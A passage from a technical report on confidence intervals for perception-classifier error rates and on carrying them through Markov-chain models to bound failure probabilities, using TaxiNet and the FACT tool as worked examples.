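With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 200$, the average estimate is 0.000162, which is 29% too high. The estimate is still not cautious, because about 45% of test sets contain fewer than 10 misses and give an estimate below the true value, while 42% give one above it. The average is high because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates. The bias shrinks as $1/n$ and the standard error only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bias matters less in large samples.

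### The delta method

With one rate, an engineer can transform the ends of its interval. A chain usually depends on many rates, and the standard way to combine their errors is the delta method, which *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) explains as a first-order Taylor approximation. Let $f$ be the failure probability as a function of the entry rates $p_{ij}$, with true state $i$ and label $j$, and let $g_{ij}$ be the derivative of $f$ with respect to $p_{ij}$. Near the true rates,

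$$f(\hat p) \approx f(p) + \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,(\hat p_{ij} - p_{ij}).$$

The variance of this sum depends on how the errors in the rates vary together. Each image in row $i$ receives exactly one label. Let $I_j$ be 1 if the label is $j$ and 0 otherwise. Then $I_j$ has variance $p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})$. For two different labels the product $I_j I_k$ is always zero, so their covariance is $-p_{ij}\,p_{ik}$. Averaging over $n_i$ independent images divides both by $n_i$. Different rows use different images, so their errors are independent, and the variance of the failure probability is approximately

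$$\operatorname{Var} f(\hat p) \approx \sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\Big[\sum_j p_{ij}\,g_{ij}^2 - \Big(\sum_j p_{ij}\,g_{ij}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The bracket is the variance of $g_{ij}$ over the labels that an image from row $i$ can receive. A row in which all labels have the same consequences adds nothing to the total variance, however few images it has. To get a 95% interval, the engineer inserts the estimated rates, takes the square root to get the standard error, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimated failure probability.

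The derivatives come from the same linear equations that a model checker solves. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, give them in closed form for expected rewards, and for a failure probability they become

$$g_{ij} = \sum_{s} v_s\, x_{K(s,j)},$$

where the sum runs over the states $s$ with true state $i$, $v_s$ is the expected number of visits to $s$, and $x_{K(s,j)}$ is the failure probability from the state to which label $j$ leads. In the three-miss system the visits are $1$, $p$ and $p^2$, and the failure probabilities after a miss are $p^2$, $p$ and $1$. The sum is $3p^2$, the derivative of $p^3$. For a model with 5,000 states and 921 parameters, Badings and colleagues computed all the derivatives in 20 seconds, and most confusion matrices have far fewer entries.

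The method can give absurd intervals when applied directly to a small probability. For the three-miss system, the standard error is 0.000116 and the interval runs from −0.0001 to 0.00035. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is less than half the exact limit of 0.00073. If the true miss rate is 0.05, 12% of test sets have six misses or fewer, and all of these give intervals entirely below the true failure probability.

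It is better to apply the method to the logarithm of the failure probability and transform the ends back. For a single rate with count $c$ in a row of $n$ images,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log \hat p) \approx \frac{1-p}{np} \approx \frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{n}.$$

The standard error of $\log \hat p^{\,3}$ is three times that of $\log \hat p$, or 0.92, and the interval becomes 0.00002 to 0.00077. Fewer than 1% of test sets now give an interval entirely below the true value.

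Ignoring the covariance within a row can make the interval much too wide. In Badithela and colleagues' example, a car starting at speed 10 stops correctly for a pedestrian with probability $(12/15)^9 \times 10/15$, about 0.0895. Their matrix is invented, but suppose it came from 150 images of pedestrians, with 100 labelled "pedestrian", 20 "object" and 30 "empty". The standard error of the logarithm is then 0.41, and the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.20. Treating the rates for "pedestrian" and "object" as independent would give a standard error of 0.58 and an interval from 0.03 to 0.28. This interval is too wide because an image that moves from "pedestrian" to "object" still makes the car brake in nine of the ten steps.

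The approximation's accuracy depends on the shape of $f$. Gavrilopoulos, Trevezas and Votsi (2026), in *Matrix asymptotic calculus for plug-in maximum likelihood estimators in finite Markov chains*, tested it on a three-state chain whose transition probabilities they estimated from simulated runs. For the probability that the system is working after five steps, which involves only powers of the transition matrix, the approximation needed only 500 observed transitions to predict each end of the range of the estimates to within about 0.001. It was less accurate for the mean time to failure, which involves loops. The true value was 6.9 steps, and the approximation put the middle 95% of the estimates between 5.2 and 8.6, but in five million simulations they lay between 5.4 and 9.0. With 10,000 transitions, the discrepancy at each end was below 0.02.

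They also derived a second-order term that corrects most of this skew at the upper end. For runs of a chain, fully correcting the average would also require accounting for bias in the estimated transition probabilities. The rates in a confusion matrix with fixed row totals are unbiased, so the second-order term is enough.

Zero counts remain a problem because the general theorem behind the interval, stated in *Lyapunov Conditions for Differentiability of Markov Chain Expectations* (2017), requires a positive variance. An entry with a count of zero has an estimated variance of $\hat p(1 - \hat p)/n = 0$, and the logarithm of its estimated probability is undefined. The theory of Gavrilopoulos and colleagues correctly assigns no variance to an entry whose true probability is zero, but an engineer cannot tell from a count of zero whether the label is impossible or only rare. Badings and colleagues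 avoid this problem by assuming that no transition probability can become zero.

First-order error analysis of Markov chains is also used outside perception. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (Su and Rosenblum, 2013) uses condition numbers to bound how far small errors in measured parameters can shift the probability of reaching a state. In finance, *Capturing Model Risk and Rating Momentum* (2018) applies the delta method to Markov chains of credit ratings to obtain intervals for the probability that a company defaults within ten years.

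### The taxiing aircraft

The most likely route to a heading error within two moves, in which TaxiNet reports "centre" and "heading left" both times, has an estimated probability of about 0.0093. This is the product of four entry rates from four different rows. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so if the errors in the rates are independent, the variances of the logarithms simply add up:

| Entry rate | Report | $1/c - 1/n$ | Share of the variance |
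|---|---|---|---|
| 3440/4084 | centred aircraft: "centre" | 0.00005 | 1% |
| 2139/7035 | straight aircraft: "heading left" | 0.00033 | 6% |
| 1119/3304 | aircraft on the right: "centre" | 0.00059 | 11% |
| 211/1972 | aircraft pointing right: "heading left" | 0.00423 | 81% |

The sum is 0.00519 and its square root is 0.072. Since $e^{1.96 \times 0.072} \approx 1.15$, the 95% interval runs from 0.0093/1.15 to 0.0093 × 1.15, or about 0.0081 to 0.0107.

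The full probability of a heading error within two moves is 0.0098, which also includes the less likely reports that lead to the same turns. The general formula, with all labels and their covariances, gives an interval from 0.0085 to 0.0113. Again, the row for aircraft pointing right accounts for 81% of the variance.

The same 11,108 images fill both the position matrix and the heading matrix, so the two are not independent samples, though both calculations treat them as if they were. An image of a centred, straight aircraft adds one count to the first row in the table above and one to the second. If glare tends to distort both reports, the errors in the two rates are correlated.

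The strength of this correlation cannot be calculated from the published matrices, but its effect can be bounded. The logarithms of the two position rates together have a standard error of 0.025, and those of the two heading rates 0.068. With perfect correlation, the standard error of the product's logarithm would be at most their sum, 0.093, giving an interval of 0.0077 to 0.0111. Counting error is the smaller concern here, because unless the two reports are assumed to be independent, the range is still zero to 0.033, however many images the team adds to the two matrices.

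### Ranking the entries

The rate 211/1972 contributes the largest share of the variance because it has the smallest count. The derivatives alone would not explain this, since a 1% change in any of the four rates changes the product by 1%. An entry's share of the variance reflects both its effect on the result and its uncertainty, so it shows where the counting error comes from.

The example of Badings and colleagues shows how far the two rankings can differ. A delivery vehicle follows a fixed route through an area with five types of terrain, each with its own unknown probability of slipping. With slipping rates estimated from between 12 and 60 trials per terrain, the model predicts a journey of 25.51 steps, while the true expected value is 21.62. The journey time is most sensitive to the fourth terrain, with a derivative of 22.96 against 16.00 for the first. But the team has 60 trials on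 the fourth terrain and only 12 on the first. The variance that a terrain adds is

$$g^2\,\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n},$$

which is 5.3 for the first terrain and 2.2 for the fourth, out of a total of 8.4. The first terrain thus causes 64% of the variance and the fourth 26%. The standard error is 2.9 steps, so an error of 3.9 steps is unremarkable.

Badings and colleagues make the same choice using a different calculation. They compute an upper bound on the journey time and differentiate it with respect to the number of trials. One more trial on the first terrain lowers the bound by about 2.74 steps, and one more on the fourth lowers it by 0.07.

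An entry with a count of zero always comes last in a ranking by estimated variance, even if it counts the misclassification that could cause a crash. An engineer should therefore list the zero entries separately and check what the system would do after receiving each of those labels.

### Bootstrap and posterior sampling

Two simulation methods avoid derivatives. One is the bootstrap, which treats the test set as if it were the whole population of images. A program draws a new test set of the same size from it, with replacement, then recomputes the confusion matrix, rebuilds the chain and computes the failure probability. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Gavrilopoulos and colleagues suggest the bootstrap for models in which formulas for the covariance become unwieldy. For the aircraft, drawing whole images and filling both matrices from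 them would also reproduce the correlation between position and heading errors that the delta method left out.

The bootstrap interval is too narrow when the test set contains few or no examples of the rare errors that cause system failure. If the detector missed none of 200 pedestrians, no redrawn test set contains a miss, and the interval runs from zero to zero. If it missed one, the middle 95% of the redrawn sets contain between 0 and 3 misses. The upper limit for the three-miss failure probability is then $0.015^3$, about 0.0000034, whereas the exact interval for the miss rate gives a limit of 0.000021, about six times as high. Even with 10 misses, the bootstrap interval is 0.000008 to 0.00051, and the exact upper limit is 0.00073.

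Posterior sampling starts from a prior distribution for each row of the matrix, usually a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one parameter $\alpha_j$ for each label $j$. After the test, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_j + c_j$, where $c_j$ is the row's count for label $j$, so the prior works like extra counts. A program draws every row from its posterior, computes the failure probability and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% credible interval.

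With a uniform prior (every $\alpha_j = 1$), 10 misses in 200 images give an interval from 0.000021 to 0.00072 for the three-miss system, close to the exact interval. Unlike the bootstrap, the method also gives a usable answer when a count is zero, but the prior then largely determines that answer. After no misses in 200 images, the uniform prior gives a 95% upper credible limit of 0.0000032 on the failure probability, while $\alpha_j = 1/2$, another common choice, gives 0.0000009.

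A uniform prior can also overstate the failure probability when the matrix has many labels. A row with 15 labels and 30 images receives 15 extra counts, a third of the total. Each label that never occurred in that row then has a posterior mean probability of 1/45. If predicting one of those labels would cause an aircraft to steer off the taxiway, most of the computed failure probability may come from the prior.

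In the taxiing product, where the smallest count is 211, the delta method, the bootstrap and posterior sampling give nearly the same interval. They diverge when an important entry has few or no counts. None of the three guarantees 95% coverage in a finite sample, so a guaranteed bound on the failure probability has to start from guaranteed intervals for the entries.

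## Confidence intervals for the entries of the matrix

The count $c$ of a label in a confusion matrix row of $n$ independent images has a binomial distribution. An interval for the label's true rate $p$ therefore depends only on $c$, $n$ and the error level $\delta$ that the team accepts, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval.

### A single entry

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that the observed count does not contradict too strongly. Its upper end $u$ is the rate at which a count of $c$ or less would have a probability of only $\delta/2$. Its lower end $\ell$ is the rate at which a count of $c$ or more would have that probability. Both ends are quantiles of the Beta distribution:

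$$\ell = B^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, c,\; n-c+1\right), \qquad u = B^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, c+1,\; n-c\right),$$

where $B^{-1}(q; a, b)$ is the value below which a Beta variable with parameters $a$ and $b$ falls with probability $q$. If $c = 0$ the lower end is 0, and if $c = n$ the upper end is 1. The interval contains the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $n$ and every $p$. Peper and colleagues use it for this reason. Statisticians call it exact because it involves no large-sample approximation, but its coverage is usually somewhat above $1-\delta$, since counts can only be whole numbers.

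The Wilson interval uses the normal approximation. Its ends are the two solutions $p$ of

$$(\hat p - p)^2 = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n},$$

which are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $\hat p = c/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95%. Its coverage approaches $1-\delta$ as $n$ grows, but can be well below that in a finite sample. Suppose an error has a true rate of 0.00017 and the team tests 1,000 images. With a probability of 16% the error occurs at least once, and a single occurrence already gives an interval that starts just above the true rate. The "95%" interval is therefore wrong in 16% of test sets. A claim that uses only the upper end is safe from this particular failure. For a label that almost always occurs, though, the situation is mirrored and the upper end is the one that fails.

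Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval that is easiest to compute by hand:

$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Like Clopper–Pearson, it guarantees its coverage for every $n$. But its width is the same for a rare label as for a common one, so it is wider than necessary for rare errors, which are usually the ones that matter for safety.

### Several entries at once

A system model uses many entries, and the safety claim relies on all their intervals being correct. The probability that twenty independent 95% intervals all contain their true values is only $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. On average, one of the twenty is wrong, and we cannot identify which one.

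The Bonferroni correction gives each of $m$ intervals an error level of $\delta/m$ instead of $\delta$. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is then at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, $m \cdot \delta/m = \delta$, as *Multiple testing* (2026) shows using Boole's inequality. For example, twenty intervals at 99.75% have joint coverage of at least 95%. If they are independent, their joint coverage is 95.1%, so the correction is only slightly conservative. The correction doesn't require independence, so it also works for TaxiNet's position and heading matrices, which are computed from the same images.

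Some methods compute intervals for all $k$ entries of a row together. Quesenberry and Hurst replaced $z^2$ in Wilson's equation with the upper $\delta$ point of the chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. *On Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* (Goodman, 1965) changes this to the upper $\delta/k$ point with one degree of freedom, which is the Bonferroni correction applied to Wilson's interval. Both methods guarantee joint coverage only in the limit of large $n$.

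For rows with many labels, Goodman's intervals are much shorter than those of Quesenberry and Hurst. His example uses a sample of 870 failed machines with ten modes of failure. With $\delta = 0.10$, the Quesenberry and Hurst intervals are so wide that their joint error probability in large samples is below 0.002. Goodman's are about a third shorter and still meet the 10% limit. With three labels, the difference is only 2%.

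Sison and Glaz (1995), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals and Sample Size Determination for Multinomial Proportions*, use the same margin $m$ for all labels. They choose $m$ so that, if new samples were drawn from the observed proportions, all counts would stay within $m$ of the original ones with probability about $1-\delta$. The interval for each label runs from $\hat p - m/n$ to $\hat p + (m+2\gamma)/n$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, interpolates between $m$ and $m+1$. The coverage is approximate.

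Another approach bounds the total error in a row. Let $\lVert \hat p - p \rVert_1$ be the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true rates. *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees* (2017) cites a theorem by Weissman and colleagues from which it follows that

$$\Pr\big(\lVert \hat p - p \rVert_1 \ge \varepsilon\big) \le (2^k - 2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the radius

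$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(\ln(2^k-2) + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}{n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true row lies within this distance of the estimated row. The set of all rows within that distance is called an L1 ball. The guarantee holds for every $n$. The theorem also has a sharper version for rows that one label dominates, but it depends on the true rates, so an engineer who uses the estimated rates instead loses the guarantee.

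### One row, nine intervals

The row for an aircraft pointing right produced most of the counting error in the taxiing example. Of its 1,972 images, TaxiNet classified 744 as "straight", 211 as "heading left" and 1,017 as "heading right". At $\delta = 0.05$ the methods give:

| Method | Interval for 211/1972 | Width, 744 | Width, 211 | Width, 1,017 | Holds for every $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
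| *Each interval 95% on its own* | | | | | |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0937–0.1215 | 0.0433 | 0.0278 | 0.0446 | yes |
| Wilson | 0.0941–0.1214 | 0.0427 | 0.0273 | 0.0441 | no |
| Hoeffding | 0.0764–0.1376 | 0.0612 | 0.0612 | 0.0612 | yes |
| *All three jointly 95%* | | | | | |
| Clopper–Pearson at $\delta/3$ | 0.0909–0.1248 | 0.0527 | 0.0338 | 0.0544 | yes |
| Goodman | 0.0915–0.1248 | 0.0522 | 0.0334 | 0.0538 | no |
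| Quesenberry–Hurst | 0.0911–0.1252 | 0.0534 | 0.0341 | 0.0550 | no |
| Sison–Glaz | 0.084–0.131 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 | no |
| Hoeffding at $\delta/3$ | 0.0722–0.1418 | 0.0697 | 0.0697 | 0.0697 | yes |
| L1 ball | 0.0722–0.1418 | 0.0697 | 0.0697 | 0.0697 | yes |

With nearly 2,000 images, Clopper–Pearson intervals at $\delta/3$ are only about 1% wider than Goodman's. Their coverage guarantee holds at any sample size, which is worth the small extra width, so they are the natural default for a safety claim. For the dangerous entry, 211/1972, the Hoeffding interval is twice as wide as the Clopper–Pearson interval.

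The last two lines of the table agree because the row has three labels. Its three errors add up to zero, so the largest is equal in size to the other two combined, and the L1 distance is exactly twice the largest error. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) proves the corresponding result for two labels, where the L1 ball coincides with a single Hoeffding interval. The two methods differ when a row has more than three labels. With 15, the ball lets a single entry deviate 45% further than Hoeffding intervals at $\delta/15$ allow, but it limits the total deviation to about a fifth of what those intervals permit together. The tighter limit on the total helps when many small errors could add up to a failure.

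*Optimal Confidence Regions for the Multinomial Parameter* describes a confidence region based on a distance measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that penalises errors in small rates more heavily.

The 2020 paper derives its radius from Sanov's theorem. For this row, that radius is too large to be useful because, when converted to an L1 distance, it is more than twice the radius of the ball in the table.

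The Sison–Glaz intervals are narrower than Goodman's for the two common labels but 40% wider for the rare one, because Sison–Glaz uses the same margin for every label. According to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python library that offers both methods, Sison–Glaz requires at least seven labels and Goodman's method requires counts of at least 5. This row has fewer than seven labels, so its Sison–Glaz intervals are given only for comparison.

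That requirement rules out Goodman's method for most rows with rare errors. Sison and Glaz illustrate the problem with 250 observations spread evenly over 50 labels, and report coverage of 11.3% for Goodman's intervals, 72.4% for Quesenberry and Hurst's and 97.0% for their own. But these figures do not seem to measure coverage in Neyman's sense. Drawing new counts from the observed proportions and checking how often they fall inside the one region computed from the original data gives roughly the same values for the two older methods. If the intervals are recomputed for each sample and all 50 true rates are 0.02, Goodman's intervals cover all the rates jointly in about 91% of samples, which is below 95% but well above the reported 11.3%.

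### Labels that never occurred

If the true rate of a label is $p$, the probability that it never occurs in $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a count of zero:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

If an error never occurs in $n$ images, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its probability is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. TaxiNet confused left headings with right ones in 0 of 2,101 images, so the limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/2101} \approx 0.00142$, and $3/n$ gives 0.00143. The one-sided Hoeffding limit is 0.027, which is 19 times as high. For the far-left position, with 398 images, the limit for each unseen label is about 0.0075.

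The formula puts all of $\delta$ into the upper limit. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval uses half of it for the lower end, so its upper end for the same count is higher, at 0.00175. The team has to decide before the test whether an entry gets a one-sided or a two-sided interval. Although the lower end cannot be wrong when the count is zero, using the two-sided interval in general and switching to the one-sided limit in that case breaks the guarantee. If the expected count is just above 3, the one-sided limit fails in the 5% of samples where the count is zero, and the two-sided interval fails in another 1%, where the count is 8 or more.

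Software can omit the zero entries without warning. Peper and colleagues' printed algorithm computes intervals only for estimates that occur in the data. In their mountain-car experiment, a simulated car has to climb a hill using position estimates from a camera image. They collected 100 estimates for each of 1,008 combinations of position and speed. An estimate that never occurred among those 100 could still have a probability of 3%. To compute an interval for it, the program has to loop over all possible labels, not just the observed ones.

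### Dividing the error level over the matrix

A joint claim about the system has to cover every row the model uses. Peper and colleagues divide the error level by the number of possible estimates within a row, but not by the number of rows. Their running example has 1,008 rows and sorts the car's estimation errors into 11 classes, which gives 11,088 entries. Each row has joint coverage of at least 95%, but up to 50 rows could be expected to contain a wrong interval. Their theorem assumes that all the intervals are jointly correct with the stated confidence, which this division does not ensure. Dividing by 11,088 would ensure it, and would make the intervals only about 60% wider, even though the joint claim covers about a thousand times as many intervals as a single row.

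TaxiNet's two matrices have 25 and 9 entries, 34 in total. If $\delta = 0.05$ is split equally among them, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate 211/1972 runs from 0.086 to 0.131. Goodman allowed a different error level $\delta_i$ for each entry, provided the levels sum to $\delta$. If the entry with rate 211/1972 gets 0.03 and the other 33 share the remaining 0.02, its interval narrows by almost a third, to between 0.092 and 0.123, while the others widen by about 8%. The exchange is worthwhile because this entry's row accounted for 81% of the variance in the heading-error probability.

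A team can also reduce the number of intervals. A row with two labels needs only one interval, because the second rate is one minus the first. Labels that always make the controller do the same thing can share an entry.

These decisions must not depend on the test counts. Suppose twenty entries have equal true rates and equal numbers of images, and a team assigns the whole 5% to an upper limit for the entry with the fewest errors. Because this is the lowest of the twenty possible limits, it falls below the true rate whenever any of them would, which can happen in up to 64% of test sets. The 81% figure for TaxiNet also comes from the test counts, so a team could use it to choose the split for a new test set, but not for the same one. A team can instead rank the entries using a pilot set or the structure of the controller, and write down the split before it opens the test data.

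### What the test images must satisfy

The binomial formula requires the images within each row to be independent draws from the conditions the row is meant to describe. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this as an assumption of their analysis. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so a row of them contains less information than the same number of independent images. The row totals may be random, as when a team collects images first and then sorts them by true state. The intervals remain valid in that case because they hold for any given row total.

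The true labels must also be correct, and when errors are rare, even a few wrong labels matter. The limit of 0.0014 for the unseen TaxiNet confusion corresponds to three images out of 2,101. If mistakes in the recorded heading had moved three such confusions into another row, the correct count would be 3 out of 2,104, with an upper limit of 0.0037. Random labelling mistakes often add apparent errors and make a classifier look worse. Labelling mistakes are dangerous when they hide errors, for example if annotators overlook the same half-hidden pedestrians that the detector misses.

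Finally, the test images must play no part in training the classifier or choosing between versions of it. Păsăreanu and colleagues had no access to TaxiNet's training data, so they had to rely on their industry partner to keep the training and test images separate.

Using the test set to choose between versions of a classifier makes the confidence limit for the chosen version too low more often, even if no version was trained on that set. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a detector on the same 200 pedestrians, and all of them have a true miss rate of 0.05. For a single version, the one-sided 95% upper limit falls below 0.05 if the detector misses at most 4 pedestrians, which happens in 2.6% of test sets. If the team keeps the version with the fewest misses, and the versions err independently, the limit is too low in 41% of cases. In practice, different versions tend to miss the same difficult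 pedestrians, so the figure would be lower. The Bonferroni correction also fixes this problem. If each version's limit is computed with $\delta/20$ instead of $\delta$, the limit for the chosen version is too low in 4.6% of cases.

Tuning a threshold has a similar effect. A detector typically gives each image a score and reports "pedestrian" if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose 40 test images have scores in a doubtful range, where every score is equally likely to come from a pedestrian or a clear crossing. Any threshold in this range would produce 20 errors on average in 40 new images of this kind. As the team raises the threshold through the range, the number of errors on the test set rises by one at each pedestrian and falls by one at each clear crossing. This is a random walk of 40 steps, and its lowest point is on average 4.6 below its start. A team that picks the threshold with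 the fewest errors therefore counts about 15.4 on average instead of 20. These lower counts go into the matrix, and the interval formulas do not correct for the search.

The team can set the threshold on the test set without invalidating the upper limit on the miss rate if it decides in advance to allow exactly $c$ misses and sets the threshold at the $(c+1)$-th lowest pedestrian score. The true miss rate then has a Beta distribution with parameters $c+1$ and $n-c$, provided no two scores are equal. The upper Clopper–Pearson limit is a quantile of this distribution, so it has exactly its stated coverage. If the team also considers false alarms or compares the results of several thresholds, it needs to choose the threshold on a separate validation set, fix it, and then count the test-set errors once.

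## Carrying the intervals through the model to the failure probability

Joint intervals for the entries give an interval for the failure probability by a short argument. Let $C$ be the set of all matrices whose entries lie in their intervals and whose rows each add up to 1. Let $f(p)$ be the failure probability of the chain built from the matrix $p$. If every interval contains its true rate, the true matrix belongs to $C$, because the true rates in a row also add up to 1. Therefore

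$$\min_{p' \in C} f(p') \;\le\; f(p) \;\le\; \max_{p' \in C} f(p').$$

All the entry intervals contain their true values simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the range from the minimum to the maximum failure probability contains the true one with at least that probability. The actual coverage is usually higher, because the range can contain the true failure probability even when one of the entry intervals misses its true value.

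Whichever specification $f$ refers to, if the entry intervals all contain their true values, the ranges for every specification and controller are correct too. A team can therefore check ten requirements, or redesign the controller after seeing the matrix, without another Bonferroni correction, provided it chose which entries to bound and how to divide the error level among them beforehand.

For the most likely route to a heading error of the taxiing aircraft, the minimum and maximum are easy to find. Its probability is a product of four entry rates, so it is smallest when all four are at their lower ends and largest when all four are at their upper ends. Clopper–Pearson intervals at $\delta = 0.05/4$ are:

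| Entry rate | Estimate | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3440/4084 | 0.8423 | 0.8276 | 0.8563 |
| 2139/7035 | 0.3041 | 0.2904 | 0.3179 |
| 1119/3304 | 0.3387 | 0.3182 | 0.3596 |
| 211/1972 | 0.1070 | 0.0903 | 0.1255 |
| Product | 0.0093 | 0.0069 | 0.0123 |

The delta method gave 0.0081 to 0.0107 for the same product, about half this width. Part of the difference comes from the Bonferroni correction, which widens each interval by a factor of about 1.27. The rest comes from calculating the upper end with all four rates at their limits at once, whereas independent errors partly cancel in the delta method. If the team needs only an upper limit and decides this in advance, one-sided intervals lower that limit from 0.0123 to 0.0120.

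### A formula for the failure probability

Most systems have too many paths to do this calculation by hand. Parametric model checking automates the first part by treating the transition probabilities as unknowns and deriving a formula for the failure probability in terms of them. For a Markov chain, this formula is always a rational function (one polynomial divided by another), and the division comes from loops in the chain.

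Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), in *FACT*, give a small example. A call to a web service succeeds with probability $x_1$ and times out with probability $x_2$. After a timeout, the system tries again with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives up. The probability of giving up on the first attempt is $0.9x_2$, and each further attempt multiplies it by $0.1x_2$. Summing the series gives

$$\frac{0.9\,x_2}{1 - 0.1\,x_2} = \frac{9x_2}{10x_1 + 9x_2}.$$

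FACT, the tool this paper describes, turns such a formula into a confidence interval. The user supplies a chain, a PCTL property, a confidence level and the observed counts for each row. PRISM produces the formula, and FACT computes joint intervals for the rates in it. An optimiser then searches for the smallest and largest values the formula can take when the rates lie within those intervals. Optionally, FACT can then try other ways of dividing the error level among the rows. For five models with at most five rows of unknown rates, producing the formula took less than a second and computing the interval took between 3 and 32 seconds.

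*Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2015) provides the theory behind FACT. Its Proposition 1 is the argument at the start of this section, except that it multiplies the rows' confidence levels instead of adding their error levels. Multiplying requires the rows to be statistically independent. TaxiNet's position and heading rows are not independent, so an engineer has to add their error levels, as in the Bonferroni correction. With eight rows and $\delta = 0.05$, each row then gets an error level of 0.00625 instead of 0.00639.

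The formula printed in the 2015 paper for the entry intervals is the Wilson interval for a single rate, calculated at the error level of the whole row. In a row with three or more labels, these intervals do not have the joint coverage that the proposition requires, even in large samples. The proposition holds for any intervals with that joint coverage, so Bonferroni-corrected Clopper–Pearson intervals can replace them.

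The paper's numerical examples use much wider intervals than the printed formula gives. In one example, a web application must serve at least 2% of requests without contacting its web server or file server. The probability of this is the product of two rates, estimated as 187/3174 and 3174/5884. Calinescu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.0195 to 0.0461, which includes 0.02 and so doesn't settle whether the requirement is met. The printed formula gives 0.0264 to 0.0382, which is entirely above 0.02. The reported numbers closely match the formula if the factor $z$ in front of the square root is squared.

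A second example, from a wireless sensor network, fits the same explanation. A node switches its radio on once every $T$ milliseconds to receive a schedule, and succeeds with probability $p$. Its expected radio time at start-up, in milliseconds, is

$$\frac{T - 355p + 1035p^2 - 1000p^3}{p^3},$$

and the designers allow at most 40,000. In 1,000 trials, the node received the schedule 794 times. Treating 0.794 as exact, they could set $T$ as high as 20,000. With a 99% interval for $p$, the paper finds a limit of 14,000, which is what a squared $z$ gives. The printed formula gives 17,000. Ignoring the sampling error would thus have allowed values of $T$ that the data do not support, but the extra width also excludes some that they do support.

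If later versions of FACT contain the same factor, their intervals are wider than necessary. An upper limit on a failure probability is then higher than it needs to be, so a safety claim based on it remains valid.

### Searching for a narrower interval

FACT's optional last step affects the guarantee. The program picks two rows at random, raises the confidence level of one and lowers that of the other, keeping their product the same, and recomputes the interval. It keeps the narrowest interval found and stops after a set number of attempts without improvement. In the web example, 85 rounds moved the lower end from 0.0195 to 0.0208, and the paper concludes with 95% confidence that the application meets the 2% requirement.

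The program therefore uses the test counts to choose the division, a case the proposition does not cover. The 2016 paper recommends the search when a required threshold lies inside the first interval, which is also when the choice of division is most likely to change the verdict. The search narrows the interval only modestly, by about 3% to 14% in a set of randomly generated models. For a safety claim, the team should leave the search off, which is the default, or run it only on pilot data.

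More data usually narrow the interval. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) explains that additional observations occasionally widen it slightly, because the joint intervals for the rates in a row of the confusion matrix are conservative. The wider interval is still valid.

### FACT on the taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT to compute intervals for the aircraft at confidence levels from 0.95 to 0.99. With a limit of two hours per calculation, they got no further than $N = 4$, which is three moves. Point estimates are quick even for much longer runs, but FACT has to build a formula containing all the unknown rates and then find its minimum and maximum. Both steps become harder as the runs get longer.

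The number of unknown rates matters just as much. The two matrices have 34 entries, nine of them zero. Each of the eight rows adds up to 1, so there are 26 free rates, or 17 without the zero entries. The calculation took 5.8 seconds without the unseen transitions and 140.7 seconds with them.

A different simplification would have kept the unseen transitions. The controller reacts the same way to "left" and "far left", and the same way to "right" and "far right", so each position row needs only three labels. The model then has 16 free rates, even with every zero count included. That is one fewer than the model FACT analysed in 5.8 seconds, so the calculation would probably have been feasible.

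The counts in the published FACT model also contain mistakes. For a centred aircraft, the confusion matrix has 40 images labelled "left" and 604 labelled "right", but the FACT model without the run-time guard swaps these two counts. Its PRISM counterpart has them in the correct order, so the point estimates are not affected.

Swapping the counts raises the probability of a heading error within three moves from 0.017 to 0.025, and the probability of leaving the taxiway from 0.009 to 0.014. If FACT ran the model as printed, its intervals without the guard are for an aircraft about 50% more likely to fail than the measured one.

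The model with the guard has two smaller errors. It lists 2,984 correctly labelled images of a centred aircraft, but only 2,894 fits the row total of 3,185. For the guard, it lists 7,496 passes and 1,629 failures, which add up to 9,125. In the experiment, 9,125 images passed and 1,983 failed. The pass rate is 82% either way, but its interval is about 10% too wide because it is based on 9,125 images instead of 11,108.

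Păsăreanu and colleagues report narrower intervals with the guard for both safety properties. The swapped counts exaggerate this advantage, but the correct counts confirm it for the most likely route to a heading error. With the guard, that product is

$$\frac{2894}{3185} \times \frac{1388}{5538} \times \frac{1069}{2897} \times \frac{76}{1596} \approx 0.0040,$$

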